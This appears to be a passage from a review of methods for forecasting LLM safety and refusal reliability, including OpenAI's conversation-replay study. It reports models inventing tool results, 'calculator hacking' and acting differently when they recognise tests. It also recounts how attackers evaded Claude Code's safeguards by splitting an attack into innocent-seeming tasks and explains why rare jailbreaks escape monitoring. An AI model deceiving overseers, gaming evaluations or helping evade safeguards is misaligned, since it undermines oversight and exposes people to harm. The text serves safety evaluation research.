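In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapted this kind of testing to language models. Their method, HIP-LLM, splits the operational profile into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and splits each domain into subdomains. It treats the domains as independent, so results in coding don't affect the estimate for reasoning. Subdomains of the same domain share a prior, so good results in one raise the estimate for the others, especially where there is little data. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the chance of success on a task from subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, the overall chance of success is

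$$p_L = \sum_i W_i \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}$$

where $W_i$ is the share of use that falls in domain $i$, and $\Omega_{ij}$ is the share of that domain's use that falls in subdomain $j$.

HIP-LLM is "imprecise" because the assessor can give ranges for the prior instead of exact values. For example, an assessor may believe that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many priors within those ranges and reports the highest and lowest results. It also estimates the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure.

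Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They scored correct answers rather than refusals. Lacking data on real use, they weighted each benchmark by its size, which put 85% of the weight on reading. OpenAI's replay forecasts, by contrast, start from real conversations. The expected chance of success on the next task was between about 0.80 and 0.87 for all four models, and the chance of succeeding on every task in a run fell quickly as runs got longer. Even at 0.87 per task, the chance of ten successes in a row is only about 25%.

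The most useful result is that a model's success rate can depend heavily on the profile. GPT-4o answered 91% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55% of the questions from school reading exams. Raising the weight on the exam questions from 10% to 90% would lower its success rate on reading from about 87% to 59%. The same change would lower Sonnet 4.5's rate only from about 89% to 85%, because it did similarly well on both benchmarks.

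The overall ranking is less convincing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank GPT-4o second of the four, but applying their weights to their accuracy table gives it a success rate of about 68%, the lowest by a wide margin. HIP-LLM is also not clearly more accurate than simpler methods. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.586, small samples and the correct profile, its central estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582, while a basic Bayesian model with no prior information gave 0.578. HIP-LLM's advantage is that an assessor can see how much the answer depends on the prior.

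A developer could adapt the method to refusals by using policy areas as domains, kinds of request as subdomains, and weights from natural traffic. It would have to limit the claim to tasks that each start in a fresh chat, since the method doesn't cover long conversations or agents whose tasks depend on earlier ones. It would also need to be careful about sharing a prior between subdomains, because good results on common chemistry requests, for example, would raise the estimate for a rare kind it had hardly tested, even if the model was weakest there. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the lower end of their range a "worst-case" estimate, but they mean the worst case over the assessor's prior beliefs, not over attackers.

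## Forecasting a model's behaviour by replaying past conversations

Testing on an operational profile requires inputs that resemble future use, and for a chat model the obvious source is past use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI by replaying old ChatGPT conversations through newer models, forecasting how often each model would misbehave after release, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This is the most direct test so far of what natural traffic can predict, but it concerns the prevalence of misbehaviour, which is an average, rather than the worst case, $W$.

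### The five steps

OpenAI forecasts the behaviour of a new model, $X$, with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations with the model already in use, $Y$, and picks user messages from them uniformly at random. It cuts off each conversation after the chosen message, leaving a prefix. Model $X$ then writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real ChatGPT.

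An automated system then audits the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. OpenAI adds anything important to its list of categories, finalises the grader's instructions for each category, and has the grader label the replies. OpenAI uses the share flagged in each category as its forecast. If the grader flags 25 replies in 100,000 for hate, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. A score on hard cases would need to be converted first.

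In the last step, after release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with $X$ and checks whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast was. Some forecasts turned out to be wrong. A benchmark score can't be proved wrong this way because it doesn't commit a developer to any prediction about use.

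### The data and the preregistration

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, and about 200,000 from each of the other models. The data contained no model before GPT-5, so they could make forecasts only for the three later releases.

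They tracked 20 categories. The eleven that bear on refusals cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly preregistered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main GPT-5.4 results use the April forecasts.

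After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the figures it compared its forecasts with. Both had made the simulation look better than it was. The team corrected them and published the results of all three stages, which makes the study easier to trust but weakens its main positive test. The simulation's advantage over hard-case benchmarks had a p-value of 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April forecasts and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say the final figure shouldn't count as confirmatory.

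### Which way the rates moved

A developer about to release a model may care most about whether a problem will get better or worse. Nine of the disallowed-content categories also had hard-case scores from the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI builds around earlier models' failures. Across these categories, there were 13 changes in the real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, while the hard-case scores correctly predicted 7.

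Three of the hard-case scores' six misses were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score. The scores predicted no change each time, but the real rate rose about 18-fold, fell by more than half and then rose more than fivefold, though the counts behind these rates were small. Part of the problem is that a saturated benchmark can't register a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard-case scores in 7 of 10, a much less impressive gap.

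Two of the other misses were in violent wrongdoing. In one of them, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard cases rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method was much better than chance. The simulation got 8 right and the hard-case scores got 9.

### How close the forecasts were

To forecast prevalence from hard-case scores, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category, relating the logarithm of the hard-case failure rate to the logarithm of the real rate for the three earlier models. They also tried the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the one before it. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 in violations per 100,000 replies, including two of the misalignment categories, which have no hard-case scores.

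| Category | Measured after release | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Estimate from hard cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
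| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

The simulation was more accurate than the hard-case estimates in six of the nine categories where both exist. The worst hard-case estimates were for non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, which were about 16 and 46 times too low, respectively. GPT-5.4 had a perfect hard-case score in both. The comparison is slightly unfair to the benchmarks, since each line has two parameters and was fitted to only three points. But a developer using hard-case scores this way would also have few earlier models to fit.

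The forecast that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same was much harder to beat. The preregistered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of violations. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the final p-value was 0.66. A few common kinds of misalignment account for most of the total score. The simulation did far better on lying about tools, which tripled, and far worse on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322. In the 11 disallowed-content categories, which are the closest to refusals, the published scores add up to almost a tie, so replaying the conversations was no better overall there than assuming that nothing would change.

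Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation is most useful when the rate changes. Its forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is a reasonable defence, since large changes matter most to a release decision. However, a developer learns which categories changed only after release, and selecting those categories guarantees that a no-change forecast will be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. A developer who trusted the simulation everywhere would forecast better in the categories that changed and worse in the others.

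Across all 60 forecasts, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because sexual content is much more common than extremism with every model, so any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will correlate well. On the published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used as a forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, which is probably more useful. A real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7.

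The errors also tended to make the model look safer than it was. The GPT-5.4 forecast was too low in eight of the 11 disallowed-content categories, too high in two and exact in one. Eight of the nine earlier estimates in the GPT-5.4 system card were also below the rates in the table. For sexual content, the card estimated 47.1 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 110.2, although the two measurements may not be exactly comparable.

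### Where the errors came from

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

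A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model for different things. To separate these, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. Writing $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate,

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

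The first factor on the right is the error from using old prefixes, since the model and the environment stay the same. The second is the error from the environment, since the model and the conversations stay the same. These errors can offset each other. If the old prefixes doubled the estimate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed this mismatch. This is good news for the method, because OpenAI can improve its own software more easily than it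 can predict what users will ask.

Still, the small error from old prefixes was measured on models released a few months apart with similar features. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the method would remain accurate after a sudden jump in what models can do. In the typical category, the violation rate also varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next, though OpenAI was changing its standing instructions and other settings during those weeks. The team suggests using the most recent conversations available.

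OpenAI used an improved version of this method in July 2026 to forecast disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error fell to a factor of 1.2. To cancel any remaining bias, OpenAI compared the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with the simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rate. It forecast about the same number of violations on average, with a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad mental-health responses. The statistical test for these two changes allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10% per comparison and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Because of the improvements to the method, OpenAI could no longer fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, so it did not carry out the fifth step for that release.

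Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other things that change. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might do the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. When a judging model was asked which of two continuations was real, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

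### Replaying public conversations

To test how well an outsider could forecast a model's behaviour without ChatGPT's logs, Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, better than the 50% expected from guessing.

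Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. An outsider could learn which failures are common and which are rare, but shouldn't rely heavily on any single forecast. Replaying the old conversations also revealed at least one new fault, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. WildChat prefixes triggered it in that model at a rate similar to the real one.

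WildChat was much less useful for forecasting behaviour in tool use and long tasks. In the six categories most related to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. For the misalignment categories, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Lack of access to the full product may be a bigger problem. Sheahan and Carroll measured the WildChat replies with the same safety systems as the real replies, but an outsider using an API might get neither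 those safeguards nor ChatGPT's standing instructions. The errors in an independent audit could therefore be larger.

Outside evaluators benefit mainly from being able to give the same natural prompts to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those 11, the ranking based on WildChat replies was almost identical to the Petri ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

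Of the study's results, this one comes closest to suggesting that ordinary traffic can predict performance under stress. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Even in the first, a model could rank well and still have a severe weakness, because both rankings use aggregate scores. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order.

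### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to label each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, often because the user was informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for the study's traditional evaluations, apparently because those had obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

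A model can recognise a test when asked without having thought about it while answering, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. The rates in replayed traffic were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic on every measure.

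A model may behave more cautiously when it recognises a test, which can inflate its refusal score. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it thinks it is being tested and 90% when it doesn't. On a benchmark it always recognises, it would score about 99% however many prompts were added. In traffic where it suspects a test 5% of the time, it would refuse about 90% of harmful requests, so its failure rate would be nearly ten times higher than on the benchmark.

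It is unknown how much recognising a test inflates a model's refusal scores. The study's traditional evaluations covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, and included no refusal benchmarks. OpenAI says that many of its evaluations come from production traffic and don't have this problem. The concern is therefore greatest for refusal tests made of invented prompts, and a developer could check for it by measuring and reporting how often the model recognises each test.

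Newer models seem more likely to suspect that they are being evaluated, even on replayed tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one trigger may be tools returning errors or files changing unexpectedly. These also happen in real use, so signs of evaluation awareness don't always mean that the simulation has gone wrong.

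Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned actions in these tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 53% reduction. Excluding tasks where either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was 57%. This is some evidence that awareness of testing didn't produce the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra, which mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

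### The rarest failures

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A kind that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore 20 in 700,000 (0.00286%), or about one reply in 35,000.

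The audit found no new misalignment in GPT-5.4's real traffic. This shows that there was none above the threshold only if the audit detects everything that appears ten times, and the evidence for that is thin. Calculator hacking was the only new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these models. The audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release, but it was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer behaviours.

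OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The two figures describe different tasks, and counting a known behaviour takes fewer examples than discovering an unknown one. Three of the four samples contained about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour at OpenAI's limit would appear about once in each. By the zero-failure formula, it would have roughly a 37% chance of not appearing in a given sample at all. The method therefore can't measure a rate of one in 200,000 well, because that is about where it stops detecting behaviours.

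A working jailbreak could easily be rarer than either limit. Suppose three people in the 700,000 conversations used a new jailbreak to get help with fraud, and it worked every time. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, a sample of that size would already contain about 80 violations in the non-violent wrongdoing category, so nobody would notice three more.

The sample also leaves out many places where an attacker might work, so the forecasts don't cover them. It excludes the API, Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's employees, conversations with file attachments, Temporary Chats, and users who opted out of sharing their data. The new model also writes only one reply to each prefix, so a user who was trying to break the old model never gets to respond to the new one. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts, but they were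 trying to estimate average rates, which a few attackers adapting over several turns would barely affect.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can miss severe but rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest choosing prefixes that are more likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate for that choice, but this wouldn't help if a new model's abilities created dangers that old conversations don't bring out. OpenAI therefore treats the method as a complement to red-teaming and other adversarial tests, which it says "remain necessary."

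## Where testing on expected use breaks down

Operational testing and replay both depend on future conversations resembling the ones in the sample. They may not, either because people's habits change or because an attacker looks for whatever the sample missed. Errors caused by changing habits are easier to limit than those caused by an attacker.

### When the profile is wrong

Software engineers have reached very different findings on how much a wrong operational profile matters. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a program whose faults they already knew, so they could compare predicted with actual reliability under several profiles. Errors in the profile didn't affect the predictions much, although this depended on how accurately they had tested the program. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in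 *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, simulated programs with random structures and found that errors in the reliability estimate grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, suggests why the answer varies. If testers run a piece of code often, they have probably found and fixed its worst faults, but faults in rarely run code may remain. Suppose piece $j$ makes up a share $L_j/L$ of the program, runs $q_j$ times per test, and will run $q'_j$ times per use under the new profile. Bishop's upper limit on the failure rate then grows by the factor

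$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\,\frac{q'_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose a program has three equally long pieces, one that always runs and two alternative branches. If testers send 99% of tests down one branch and users later split evenly between the two, the less-tested branch runs 50 times as often in use as in testing, and $S$ is about 17. If the testers had split their tests evenly, $S$ would be 1 however users divided between the branches.

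Bishop tried this on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. A set of 10,000 test inputs clustered around middle values never reached six of the 140 pieces of code that could run. Switching to evenly spread inputs after testing raised the limit 115-fold, and switching to mostly extreme values raised it 346-fold. But when the tests themselves used evenly spread inputs, neither switch changed the limit by more than about 20%. For a second program, which processes descriptions of antennas, the factors were 1.1 and 3.8. The limits held when Bishop checked them against known faults in both programs.

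Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, reached a similar conclusion about an online shop. They calculated an upper limit on the relative change in each component's use if customers were heavy buyers instead of occasional ones. The limit was roughly a thousand times larger for payment, which occasional buyers seldom reach, than for browsing. They also point out that rarely run components often do critical jobs, such as recovering from errors.

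A chat model's handling of dangerous requests is also rarely used but critical. Bishop recommends extra tests for the least-used code, which programmers can find by counting how often each line runs. That advice is hard to apply to a chat model because its developers have no comparable list of behaviours to check for gaps.

The profile can also be right at first and then change. Williams and colleagues mention new third-party tools, world events, seasonal habits and even privacy updates, which can change the conversations OpenAI is able to sample. The error from old conversations was small in their study, but a simple limit shows when it could matter. If a share $s$ of future conversations is of kinds that the sample lacked, and the rest fail at the old rate $R$, the new rate $R'$ satisfies

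$$R' \le (1-s)R + s$$

Ordinary drift in user traffic can invalidate a claim that failures are very rare, though it has little effect on a more modest claim. Suppose one in every 1,000 future conversations is of a new kind and, in the worst case, the model fails in all of those. A measured failure rate of 1% would rise to about 1.1%, but a measured rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise to about 101 in 100,000, a hundredfold increase.

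### A maintenance mode missing from the record

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes how a long, clean operating record can mislead. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that lets engineers inspect its internal data. A particular combination of input values turns the mode on, and while it is on, the software routinely fails to do its normal job. The supplier's records usually leave out maintenance sessions because nobody regards them as normal use. If a customer relies on those records and installs the software in a system whose inputs occasionally include that combination, the software will fail whenever the combination comes up, even though the new inputs otherwise match the old ones.

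*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a fuller version of the example and concludes that the distribution of future inputs must be the same as in the record: "Not merely similar; but identical." No chat model could meet that standard, and the limit above shows that a small difference need not matter for a modest claim. The example is more useful as a warning that even ten million more conversations would give no evidence about an input that never occurs in them.

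Ladkin also tells of a developer who assured safety assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. They found the dependency by creating a condition that normal use might never have produced.

### One profile for many users

Even an accurate usage profile may describe few of the people it covers. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that developers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. One person may repeatedly hit a fault that another person running the same software never encounters. Their requirements may also differ, so an answer acceptable to one is a failure for the other.

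Zhao separates how often a group of users makes a request from how the group words it. The distinction matters because models can be very sensitive to how a prompt is presented. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, an open model, by up to 76 percentage points. The article sets out a research agenda and has no new data, so it doesn't establish how much refusal rates differ between groups.

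An average can hide such a difference. Suppose a model fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations with most users but in 1 in 1,000 with the 1% who write in a language it handles badly. The overall rate is about 2 in 100,000, a fiftieth of the rate for the smaller group. A developer could report the groups separately, but it would need 3,000 conversations from the smaller group without a failure to support even the claim that the group's rate is below 1 in 1,000. Because the group makes up 1% of traffic, collecting that many would take a random sample of about 300,000 conversations. OpenAI also removes identifying details, which presumably makes it harder to sort the results by user.

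A few heavy users can also dominate the average refusal rate. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied people who used WildChat's free chatbot to write stories. They grouped edited versions of the same prompt into families and traced these to 2,583 apparent users. The median user had one family, and the most active had 5,560, about 23% of all families. That user may be several people, because the researchers merged internet addresses that sent nearly identical prompts. A refusal rate calculated on data like this could largely reflect how the model responds to one user's story requests.

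### When someone chooses the inputs

For security claims, Zhao rules out treating attackers as one more user group with its own profile, because adaptive attackers choose their inputs in response to the defences. How often an input occurred in past traffic therefore does not predict how often an attacker will send it. Ladkin notes that a malicious insider who knew about the maintenance mode could trigger it almost continually, so a fault that an ordinary customer might meet once a year would put the system out of action.

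The effect on the overall failure rate can still be tiny. Let $r$ be the failure rate in ordinary conversations, $a$ the share of conversations that come from determined attackers, and $q$ the attackers' success rate. The total failure rate is

$$T = (1-a)\,r + a\,q$$

Suppose $r$ is 1 in 100,000 and $a$ is 1 in 1,000,000. A million conversations then contain about 10 failures if the attackers always fail and about 11 if they always succeed. Raising the attackers' success rate from 0 to 100% increases the total by only about 10%. A replay forecast of 10 failures per million that is accurate to within a factor of two is compatible with any true rate from 5 to 20 per million, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

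Counting failures after release is more precise but still needs a very large sample. Even if the developer knew the ordinary rate exactly and its grader made no mistakes, it would need about 40 million conversations for the extra failures to put the total two standard deviations above the expected count. The developer would then have to show that attackers caused the increase, even though a change in season or in the standing instructions could easily cause an equally large one.

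The total failure rate can fall even when a model becomes less safe against attackers. If one in a million conversations is an attack, a new model could cut ordinary failures from 10 to 8 per million while the attackers' success rate rises from 0 to 100%, and the total would still fall from 10 to 9 per million. The developer could truthfully report a 10% improvement in the failure rate on natural traffic, although attackers would succeed a hundred times over a hundred million conversations.

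The result depends on the attackers being rare. If they accounted for one conversation in 1,000 and always succeeded, the total would rise from about 10 to about 1,010 per million, an obvious increase. Natural traffic can therefore reveal weaknesses to popular jailbreaks, but it reveals much less about unusual methods used by a small group, which are more worrying when one success could do great damage.

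### Users respond to refusals

So far the profile has been independent of the model, but refusals also change what people send next. Deshmukh and colleagues studied what WildChat users did after a refusal. Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. For the average user, about 36% of these resends were not refused. Users who retried in both a new conversation and the old one succeeded 28% of the time in the new one and 7% in the old one.

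These numbers come from story prompts, many of them sexual, so they may not apply to people seeking help with weapons. They do show that when users retry, a refusal rate can overstate the share of people who are ultimately denied help. Suppose 1,000 people each make one harmful request and the model refuses 900. If 17% of the refused users try once more and 36% of them succeed, 55 more people get help. The model has then refused about 87% of messages, but 15.5% of people have received help, up from 10% after their first attempts.

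It is less clear whether users learn better attacks from refusals. Resending the same prompt may succeed only because the model samples its answers at random. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 83.1% of first jailbreak prompts came at the start of a family of edits, which suggests that people usually arrive with a jailbreak instead of turning to one after a refusal. They may have learned it in an earlier session or from someone else. Some nearly identical prompts came from different internet addresses, perhaps because users had shared them on a forum, but Deshmukh and colleagues think it is simpler to assume that one person used several networks. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people share what works, though it is good evidence that they persist.

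If users share successful prompts, a new defence will change the traffic that the developer uses to judge it. Blocking a popular jailbreak raises the refusal rate at first, because people keep sending the old prompt. Once they give up or find a replacement, the rate may rise or fall. Replaying old conversations can't capture this, because they contain users' reactions to the old model's refusals.

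### Harm in ordinary-looking pieces

An attacker may also avoid refusals by never asking for anything that looks harmful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents such a case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the attackers had tried to infiltrate about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic had high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

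The group's human operators chose the targets and built a system that used Claude Code to carry out much of the work. Anthropic says the operators got past the model's safety training by splitting the attacks into small, innocent-seeming tasks and withholding the full context.

A grader shown only one of these tasks might well have passed the answer, and would have been right under the usual rules. The request might not even have been counted among the harmful requests used to calculate a refusal rate. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only contain more tasks that each looked acceptable. Grading whole conversations would catch some attacks but miss those spread over several conversations or accounts. Ordinary work is often spread across conversations too. For 94.2% of edited prompts in the WildChat stories, the closest earlier version was in a different conversation.

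This method suits computer security because many of the individual tasks have legitimate uses. It should work less well when one essential step is recognisably dangerous by itself. The attacker also needs enough skill to divide the work and combine the results. Anthropic detected the campaign, so monitoring actual use can reveal an attack that a refusal rate would miss. But detecting one campaign doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

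### What traffic data can still do

Traffic data contains real attempts at misuse, which is an advantage over tests that researchers invent. WildChat may contain more of these attempts than most services' logs, since its users didn't have to register. Such logs show developers which jailbreaks people actually use, while a red team might spend weeks on one that nobody would try.

Monitoring user traffic can reveal a new attack early. If a jailbreak starts with a few users and then spreads, a developer that notices the first cases can block it before it reaches thousands of people. This is valuable for fraud or harassment, where most of the harm comes from repetition. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because the developer may learn of the attack only after someone has used it to get help.

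A developer can also examine the riskiest traffic more closely by using stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. The developer divides conversations into groups, samples the riskier ones more heavily, and then weights the results to match each group's real share of traffic.

Suppose a developer has 10 million conversations and can grade only 100,000. The conversations contain 100 failures, and a classifier has flagged 50,000 conversations as risky, including 90 of the failures. A uniform sample would contain about one failure. If the developer instead grades every flagged conversation and 50,000 of the others, it will find all 90 flagged failures, which is much better for studying or fixing them.

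Sampling flagged conversations more heavily doesn't give a better guarantee about the total number of failures. Each graded conversation from the unflagged group represents 199 conversations, and the developer will probably miss all 10 failures there. By the zero-failure formula, the unflagged group could still contain about 600 failures. The uniform sample, which found one failure, would have supported an upper limit of about 470 for all the traffic. Heavier sampling works well for attacks that the classifier recognises, but an attacker who disguises a request is trying to keep it from being flagged.

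Weighting also can't make up for conversations the developer never collected. Zhao makes this point about kinds of use that a sample excludes, such as the API traffic missing from OpenAI's replay study.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method that estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a given query with 5% of the samples that ordinary repeated sampling would need. The method uses a second model that is more likely to give harmful answers, then corrects for the difference between the two models. A developer could use it to find logged requests that the model refused once but would sometimes answer. To estimate how often an attacker's prompt works, the developer would still need that prompt or one very like it.

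## Predicting what many attempts will achieve from a few

A tester who already has an attacker's prompt can measure how often it works. But the tester may be able to make only a few hundred attempts, while an attacker with a script can make many thousands. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to estimate from a small sample what an attacker would achieve with more attempts.

### The arithmetic of repetition

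If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model refuses 99.5% of attempts, $p$ is 0.005, and the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. Attempts are roughly independent if the model samples its words at random each time, but not if part of the system always gives the same result. For example, a classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block it all 200 times.

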